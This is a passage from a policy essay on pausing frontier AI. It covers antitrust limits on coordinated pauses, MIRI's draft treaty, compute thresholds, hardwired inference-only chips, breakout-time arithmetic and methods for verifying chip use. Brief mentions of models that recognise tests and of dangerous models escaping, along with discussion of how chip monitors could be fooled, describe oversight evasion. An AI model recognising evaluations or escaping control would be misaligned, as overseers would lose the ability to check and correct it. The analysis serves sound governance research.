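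Even without a limit, publishing the scores lets outsiders see whether progress is speeding up within one company's models. Zvi has called on Anthropic to publish its own, but he suspects that securities law makes this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. He also quotes the company's prospectus, which says that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

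### Antitrust law and the advantage of incumbents

Competition (antitrust) law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so an agreement among AI companies to delay better models could look like a cartel, even if its purpose were safety. Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main obstacles to coordinated pausing. Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

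Whether competition law allows companies to slow development together depends on what they agree to do. A common way of measuring perplexity is easier to defend than a promise not to go below 0.70, because it leaves each company free to compete. Alaga and Schuett think a third party that passes on warnings could avoid some of the problem. But if every company has signed a contract to pause when the auditor tells it to, a court might still see an agreement among rivals. The voluntary White House accord can't change competition law, but Congress could require the slowdown or exempt it.

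The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that companies should set standards together without waiting for Congress, with embedded evaluators making their promises easier to verify. Joint standards seem reasonable for test methods and security, but much riskier for limits on progress.

Some critics object that large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, accuses the leading labs of shutting out newcomers and complains that Amodei says nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, similarly accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

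Common rules could favor large developers, because audits and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for a small frontier developer as for a large one. A compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, though not one that tried to catch up with the leaders. A capability limit has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit were a score of 0.70, with lower scores meaning greater capability. OpenAI's model at 0.76 could then improve by 0.06, and Microsoft's by almost twice as much. The leader would have to stop first while its competitors caught up. OpenAI's support for such a limit is therefore hard to explain as a simple attempt to keep rivals out, though who chose the number would matter a great deal.

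| Proposal | Can anyone measure the trigger? | Easiest way to game it | Antitrust problem | Who gains? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated pausing | Only after someone defines "fail" and "similar" | Weak or late tests | Serious, unless law requires it | Possibly companies that are behind |
| Power to block models | Partly, through independent tests | Models that recognise tests | Little, because government decides | Large companies, through fixed costs |
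| Waiting period | Dates are easy, "significantly greater" is hard | Many small upgrades | Little if a company acts alone or the law requires it | Possibly companies with older models |
| Perplexity limit | Yes for pretraining, with shared data | More training after pretraining | Serious, unless law requires it | Companies below the limit |

A law would therefore solve more of these problems than a private agreement, but passing one could be difficult. The Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and The Straits Times reports that the new Congress may clash with President Trump, who opposes broad restrictions on AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams.

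### Preparing before anyone agrees to slow down

Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They do think that governments should prepare now, because pacing will be impossible later without the right information and tools. A badly prepared government might also react to public anger with a crude measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres. They would accept only measures that meet five criteria:

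1. They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries.
5. They don't create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

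Publishing perplexity scores does well on all five criteria. A binding perplexity limit does worse on the third, because it would delay useful models even if the danger proved imaginary. A slowdown by one company alone fails the fourth. The waiting period is narrow and imposes a fairly small burden, but it would also fail the fourth if only the careful companies or countries adopted it.

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations that they believe pass. They want companies to share more information about how far they have automated their research, but would make disclosure compulsory mainly for matters such as risk management and incidents. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a bill they discuss, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models used inside a company, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. They also recommend building government expertise, developing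 verification technology, and helping society recover from AI-driven disruption.

If pacing becomes necessary, one proposal is to first define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed it, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is milder than a halt, and it redirects researchers and chips to other work. It may not sway a company that expects the risky research to put it far ahead, because the incentive would have to be worth more than the lead.

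They also recommend extending America's lead over China, to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. In the payoff table, though, players race because they fear falling behind. A larger American lead might make it safer for the United States to slow down while giving China more reason to speed up.

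## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

If a single country stops developing AI, the delay lasts only until a foreign rival catches up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped but China didn't, China would catch up in around six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt, and in November 2025 published a 15-article draft treaty to bring it about. All four authors work at MIRI, the Californian nonprofit that favours an "off switch" for AI.

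### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the working limits use training compute instead:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
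| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show its code and training data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could exempt uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

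The ban would be broad. The table below compares the limit with estimates that Scher and colleagues cite for three models, and with the figures OpenAI and Meta published for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
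| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |

Under the treaty, even GPT-3 would have needed permission. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, so the treaty would roughly freeze AI at its existing level rather than return it to its 2020 level.

The treaty would also require countries to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go unregistered would be a very slow way to break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors would have to check what large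 facilities are doing as well as count their chips.

Countries would have 120 days to find and register all of these clusters. That looks unrealistic, since the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year, according to an appendix to the same paper.

Compute limits become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after about four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run does today, and anyone with 16 unregistered chips could complete the smaller run in a week. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by as much as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the four years to less than 14 months.

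The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered computers, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on AI applications such as drug discovery would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

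To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They admit that a small group trying a new approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

### Who decides, and what happens to cheats

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could tighten the limits for 30 days without asking the Council first.

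This arrangement reflects who leads in AI, but it has a serious flaw. A member's request to inspect a suspicious site would need the Council's consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Under the MIRI draft, the two powers would have inspectors at each other's registered data centres but would have to rely mostly on spies and whistleblowers to find secret ones.

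Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That member would need credible evidence, would have to publish its aims and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

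A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would also remain a possible target after leaving. Scher and colleagues want to make it much harder for a state to leave the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

None of the 15 articles specifies how many countries must join before the treaty takes effect. An appendix instead describes one possible route, which Scher and colleagues call hypothetical:

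1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits, begin tracking chips, and fund research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment and misuse.
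6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The halt has no end date, and the articles set no conditions for lifting it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest four: a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could keep the halt in place after the other was ready to lift it.

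### The argument for a long halt that starts early

Scher and colleagues start from an extinction risk of about 10%, which they say many experts accept, and argue that no other industry could operate with a risk anywhere near that. They want to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it could also end before researchers had solved alignment.

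Bostrom and others hope that AI will speed up alignment research so much that a short pause will be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI capable enough to solve the alignment problem may already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely on automated research, though such research could still succeed.

They want to start early partly because developers can't predict a model's abilities before they train it. A bigger reason is that training is much easier to police than inference. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to worry about every small cluster that could run a copy.

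This argument may already be partly out of date. The treaty lets people use existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to help much with building superintelligence. A year later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and Amodei thought AI had begun to speed up its own development. If they are right, a treaty signed now would also need the intrusive controls on inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

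### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, published *The Closing Window* in August 2026. He asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today will still be able to do it later. He finds 15 ways in which they could lose that ability and judges how easily they could recover from each:

| Barnett's judgement | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
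| Reversible | Chip owners learn to fool the monitors; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; leaders won't enforce the rules |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; scattered clusters can train dangerous models; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or war breaks out |
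| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model gets out; a model that can survive without human help gets out |

The last group is irreversible because nobody can make people forget a discovery or prove that a file no longer exists. Developers keep many copies of a model during training, and the largest downloadable models are only about a terabyte, so each fits on an ordinary hard drive. A company that deleted every copy of a dangerous model therefore couldn't prove it to a foreign government.

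Three of the four reversible problems are political, so a government's refusal to negotiate in 2026 need not be permanent. But something irreversible could happen before the government changes its mind. If the chance of that were 15% each year (a number invented for illustration), a government that waited five years would have a 44% chance of still being able to act.

Nobody knows the real number, and Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. His ratings describe how hard a problem would be to undo, not how likely it is. They are one researcher's judgements, and they assume that restraint would rely on limits on training compute. These problems would matter less to a government that wanted only liability laws or company reports.

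Barnett recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments should track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring, make companies report their models' capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. Most of this would cost little and would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down. One exception is his suggestion to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent instead, which would give the big cloud companies even more power.

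### A pause button for compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower design, a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training runs above a compute limit. The paper doesn't set the limit, but it mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical ceiling in regulatory proposals, which is ten times MIRI's.

The button would depend on three kinds of control. Technical limits would be built into the chips, chips would be traced from the factory to the user, and regulation would cover production, exports and licences. Governments would have to write rules for each, enforce them and verify compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax. A law sets the rate, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors later check for evasion.

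The mechanisms on their list all act on chips and their buyers, so researchers could continue to improve algorithms. This makes the proposal much easier to accept, but the compute limit has to keep falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let experts lower it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop to MIRI's 10²⁴ after about two years and to 10²² after a little over six. A short pause could work this way, but a long one would eventually require controls on very small clusters or on research.

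### Objections to the treaty

Restricting research would severely limit free speech. A professor could break the law by teaching a better way to train a language model. Scher and colleagues point to the American rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. But they acknowledge that courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

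They reply that they also dislike restricting research, but that a halt can't last unless research is restricted. This argument is convincing for a halt of decades but much less so for a pause of a year. It would also be hard to separate restricted research from permitted research, as it has been under the American ban on gain-of-function research. A method that makes a medical model more efficient may work just as well for a general-purpose one.

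The treaty could also concentrate power in its enforcers. Two governments could change it for every other member, because amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees. Governments could also misuse the surveillance of researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse. But this comparison assumes that superintelligence is coming soon and that someone could control it. If AI progress stalled, the world would have accepted the surveillance for little benefit. Other members should at least have a vote on amendments and a court where they can challenge abuses.

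Enforcement could also start a war. Scher and colleagues include military action openly because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter cheating, and they cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But a country that never signed the treaty has not agreed to let others bomb its data centres. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. The threat would be credible against a small country but much less so against China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons. A member could also attack because of bad intelligence, and the Council would review the evidence only afterwards. If the attacker sat on the Council, it could veto a finding that it had been wrong. All of this adds to *r*, the term in the first section's formula for the risk that the restriction itself creates.

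The lost benefits depend on how long the halt lasts. People could still use existing models, and many specialised tools could keep improving, but people would miss out on whatever more capable general AI might offer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and the treaty would remove half of it. Under the first section's rule, the halt is worthwhile only if extinction would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless halt. People who count future generations will easily accept that it is. Bostrom probably wouldn't accept this for a 40-year halt, because most people alive today would die before it ended.

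Scher and colleagues argue against the lighter plans that many people think would be enough, such as tracking only new chips. New chips will soon greatly outnumber old ones, but they say the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a secret project that gathered 100,000 of them could exceed the training limit in an afternoon. They also doubt, as MIRI did in its earlier case for a halt, that better defences can keep up with attackers.

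The treaty could be too lenient because it leaves chips in place, so a country that broke away might have a short breakout time. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times the limit in 12 days. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also end most permitted uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose the compromise of leaving chips in place because they think monitoring can work.

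The dispute over how strict the plan should be matters less for its first two stages, because a crisis channel and a list of large data centres would also help a government that wants only modest rules.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

President Trump has rejected the idea of a halt. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. He softened this a little in November, after a summit in Shenzhen, when Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on training frontier models would almost certainly fail that test, since OpenAI alone is valued at over $1 trillion. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is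 hard to reconcile with stopping the race.

China's government has been more diplomatic than the Global Times was about Amodei's call for pacing, but it hasn't offered to slow down. President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should cooperate on security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but China could do both without stopping any training runs.

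The US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit later that week to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to a headline in The Express Tribune (2026).

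In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

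The main result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned the military use of AI. Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. VOA points out that no written statement included this agreement. Nobody has explained how either side would verify compliance, and the words "major" and "involved" can be interpreted broadly.

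The two countries have done part of the first of MIRI's six stages and a little of the second. They have a dialogue, a planned warning channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. They haven't announced a joint system for tracking chips or agreed to give notice of large training runs, and neither has accepted a limit on development.

American politics could change faster than treaty negotiations. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence far smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. But Congress can't make a president negotiate a treaty, and ratifying one requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty never got.

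Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that China is ordering few of the American chips it may still buy because it is trying to make its own, and that it is probably many years behind. Export controls help a future treaty by keeping the best chips in fewer places, but they also give China more reason to build a separate supply chain, which inspectors would have to monitor too.

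## Enforcing a pause through AI chips

MIRI's draft treaty would let countries keep the chips that train frontier models and would rely on inspectors to prevent large training runs. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper with a different plan. They would gradually replace those chips with ones that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. They call this a "hardwired pause" and think it could last ten years.

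### How the hardwired pause would work

An economist, a statistician and a philosopher from the group summarised the plan for newspaper readers (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*). Fithian and Holliday gave more detail in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. The plan has four parts:

1. Governments find and register nearly all the existing chips that can train frontier models, and check that nobody uses them for that.
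2. Factories stop making training-capable chips.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead. Governments could require these to run only models that have passed safety standards.
4. Once there are enough inference-only chips, owners retire the old ones.

Retiring the old chips also reduces the compute overhang, because nobody could use them for a new race when the pause ended. Scientists who need training-capable chips could use them in "scientific preserves", where an international body would oversee declared research.

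The pause would start only if the United States and China both wanted it and could each confirm that the other was complying. How long it could last would depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Others had already proposed stopping chip production. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay from February 2026, argues that chip factories are harder to hide than data centres. The hardwired pause adds a replacement chip, so AI use could keep growing during the pause while the best models stayed the same.

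### Why a chip can run a model without being able to train one

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and every chip must share its results with the others before the next step begins. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, this is why training a very large model takes tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system.

Inference doesn't change a model's weights. To write each token of an answer, a chip reads large amounts of data from memory but does fairly little arithmetic. An ordinary AI chip uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity at this stage, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). A designer could therefore remove much of that capacity and still have a good chip for writing answers. Reading a long prompt takes more arithmetic, which limits how much the designer can remove.

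The most restrictive design builds one model into the chip. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, describes how the company Taalas stores a model's weights in read-only memory and uses a small amount of rewritable memory for data that changes. Nobody can train a model on such a chip in the normal way, because training changes the weights. The design also saves a lot of power. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, proposes a similar chip.

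Few customers want a chip that runs only one model, because a better model usually comes out within months. Eichengreen and his co-authors point out that a pause would remove this disadvantage. But it would also create a new one, because if testers later found a dangerous flaw in the model, its owner couldn't simply retrain it and might have to scrap the chip.

An inference-only chip that can load any model is more flexible but also easier to misuse. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training time attempting tasks, which is inference. Restricting these chips to approved models is therefore important, because it would stop people from running a half-trained model on them.

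### Why so few companies can make AI chips

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated scores for each stage of AI production. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration:

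| Stage | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production, by country | About 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The Dutch company ASML has no competitor in the most advanced chip-printing machines because they are extraordinarily hard to build. It makes about 60 a year and charges $200 million to $400 million for each. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the newspaper Mint. The mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. A competitor would need its own precision optics and lasers, which require specialised suppliers and engineers. In chip packaging, Taiwan's TSMC operates at a larger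 scale than any other company and produces a higher proportion of working chips.

Governments could therefore stop the supply of new training chips by controlling a few factories. China has some power here too, because it produces almost all the world's gallium. But Akimitsu finds that mineral supply is concentrated because of where countries have built refineries, not because of geology, so other countries could build their own. China is also trying to make every part of an AI chip at home. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of printing machine but still needs foreign components. A ten-year pause would give both sides plenty of time to reduce their dependence on each other.

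### How long would cheating take?

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If OpenAI used 100,000 chips for five months, the total was 500,000 chip-months. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need 500 months, or about 42 years, to do the same work.

The problem is that algorithms improve. Let *n* be the number of hidden chips, *a* the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year, and *y* the number of years since the pause began. The time needed, in months, is

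500,000 / (*n* × *a*^*y*)

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that *a* is 3. At that rate, training is 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient after five years, and 1,000 chips need only about two months. The table also shows the results if restrictions on research cut the annual improvement to a factor of 1.5, a number chosen for illustration.

| Years into the pause | 1,000 chips, efficiency triples yearly | 10,000 chips, efficiency triples yearly | 1,000 chips, efficiency rises 1.5 times yearly |
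| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42 years | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| 3 | 19 months | 8 weeks | 12 years |
| 5 | 2 months | 6 days | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 6 hours | Under an hour | 9 months |

If efficiency keeps tripling, chip controls alone can't sustain a ten-year pause. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 60 a year, after two years 1,000 chips would need only four days. Chip controls alone might be enough if research slowed down a lot, but governments would then need the restrictions on research that make MIRI's treaty so intrusive.

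These times are for matching Astra, which already exists. A cheat who wanted an advantage would have to build a more capable model, and Eichengreen and his co-authors think one well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The calculation also leaves out the many experiments developers run before a big training run. However, a cheat might save a lot of work by starting from an existing model.

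### What breakout time means for AI

In the Iran deal, breakout time depended on how much enriched uranium Iran had and how fast its centrifuges worked. For AI, the best permitted model is like the stock of uranium and the available chips are like the centrifuges. Better algorithms have no close nuclear equivalent, because a published algorithm lets everyone do more with their chips at once.

*AI Breakout Time* (2026) proposes using this measure to set the limits of a pause. Governments would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous AI. A dangerous AI here means one that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The target is long because estimates could be badly wrong. If the true breakout time were only a third of a three-year estimate, governments would still have a year to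 react.

A permitted model can be harmless and still be too close to a dangerous one. A good AI model helps researchers build a better one, so the last steps toward a dangerous model may be the fastest. Uranium enrichment is different, because enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more uranium. Governments could compensate for a stronger permitted model by allowing fewer chips. They would also have to tighten the limits if somebody leaked a better algorithm.

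A breakout time of two to three years would be hard to achieve, because the essay estimates that fully automated self-improvement is only one to two years away. The essay therefore suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models. But even if every copy disappeared, downloadable models only six to eight months behind the leaders would still be available. Reaching that breakout time might therefore require very tight limits on chips.

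In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how the time to react changes during a pause. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the capability gap is the same.

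The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring each country must pay for to deter the other from cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit on the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the limit is 25.5 months instead of 18.9. All of these limits are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project plan that Gan uses as his test case.

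The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Gan also leaves out the military secrets a country might reveal to inspectors. But his model helps explain the appeal of the hardwired pause, which would stop the growth in training compute that shortens the catch-up time, though better algorithms would still shorten it.

### Finding, checking and tracking the chips

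*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: finding hidden chips, making sure declared chips are used according to the rules, and controlling new chips. It reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that most focus more on declared chips than on the other two tasks.

| Task | Methods that largely exist | Methods that still need development or testing |
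| --- | --- | --- |
| Find hidden chips | Satellite images, sales records, building permits, electricity data, whistleblowers | Reliable detection of small or deliberately hidden clusters |
| Check declared chips | Resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, cutting the power | Cryptographic proof of what a chip did, monitors inside chips, expiring licences |
| Control new chips | Factory inspections, export licences, halting production | A system that tracks every new chip worldwide |

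Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. But it has located the facilities that house only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave around a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips is still ten times Fithian's rough figure for Astra.

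Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records aren't conclusive either, since factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw a lot of power day and night.

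According to the table above, the 10,000 chips that satellites can usually find would need more than four years to repeat the Astra run at today's efficiency. If efficiency triples yearly, a run started about 16 months from now would take them less than a year. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors can't rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 that started on the first day of the pause could repeat the Astra run in about five months, or somewhat longer if Astra's chips were faster than H100s. Concealing so many chips would be difficult, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than outside researchers.

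Declared chips are easier to monitor because inspectors know where they are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location, and its division between training and inference among the things governments can verify now or soon. Inspectors can measure a facility's power use and network traffic and rerun some of its declared work. They could also examine the largest computing jobs for signs of research into better AI, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, *Article VII* of MIRI's draft requires the power to be cut. It also allows limits on how fast chips communicate, since training normally needs much faster links than inference.

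Several groups have designed controls that would be built into AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number and, to keep running, needs a licence for that number signed with a secret key. It checks the signature using a public key built permanently into its circuits. Old licences don't work because the number changes, so a regulator could stop the chip by refusing to sign new ones.

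Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip down instead of switching it off. In their software simulations of an older Nvidia chip, limiting access to part of the chip's memory system to one-eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%. They note that most proposals for enforcing rules inside chips are still policy ideas that engineers couldn't build from. None of these designs would work on the millions of existing chips that lack the necessary circuits.

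New chips are the easiest to control, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could shut the few factories that make advanced chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for checks on a chip's location, user and purpose that could be ready in about a year. They want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking, because the American export-control bureau has too few staff. They designed the checks for export controls but think these could also help monitor an international agreement.

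Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible. They don't explain how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, or what should happen after somebody cheats.

### Proving that a chip only runs inference

Until inference-only chips replace the old stock, inspectors would have to make sure that millions of training-capable chips were doing nothing but inference. One safety researcher concluded that inspectors would need to meet at least one of three standards to slow training substantially:

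- They account for more than 95% of the chips' work, or of their memory, as approved inference.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that nobody can keep a half-trained model there.
- They recompute a sample of the chips' answers so accurately that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of what leaves the servers. Existing prototypes leave room for about 1%.

The 95% standard assumes a country might hide about 5% of its chips anyway. If cheating inside declared data centres were limited to a similar share, it would add little to what the country could do in secret.

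Nobody had demonstrated any of the three standards when the researcher wrote. The researcher later became more hopeful about accounting for memory and recomputing answers, and expected prototypes of some of these measures within months. Meeting one of the standards early enough would probably delay cheaters by at least a year, because they would have to invent new training methods. That estimate wouldn't hold if AI could invent those methods quickly.

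Fithian accepts that verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable. He argues that the scale of frontier training makes up for this, because a country would have to divert a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. That argument is good today, but it weakens as training requires fewer chips.

### Objections

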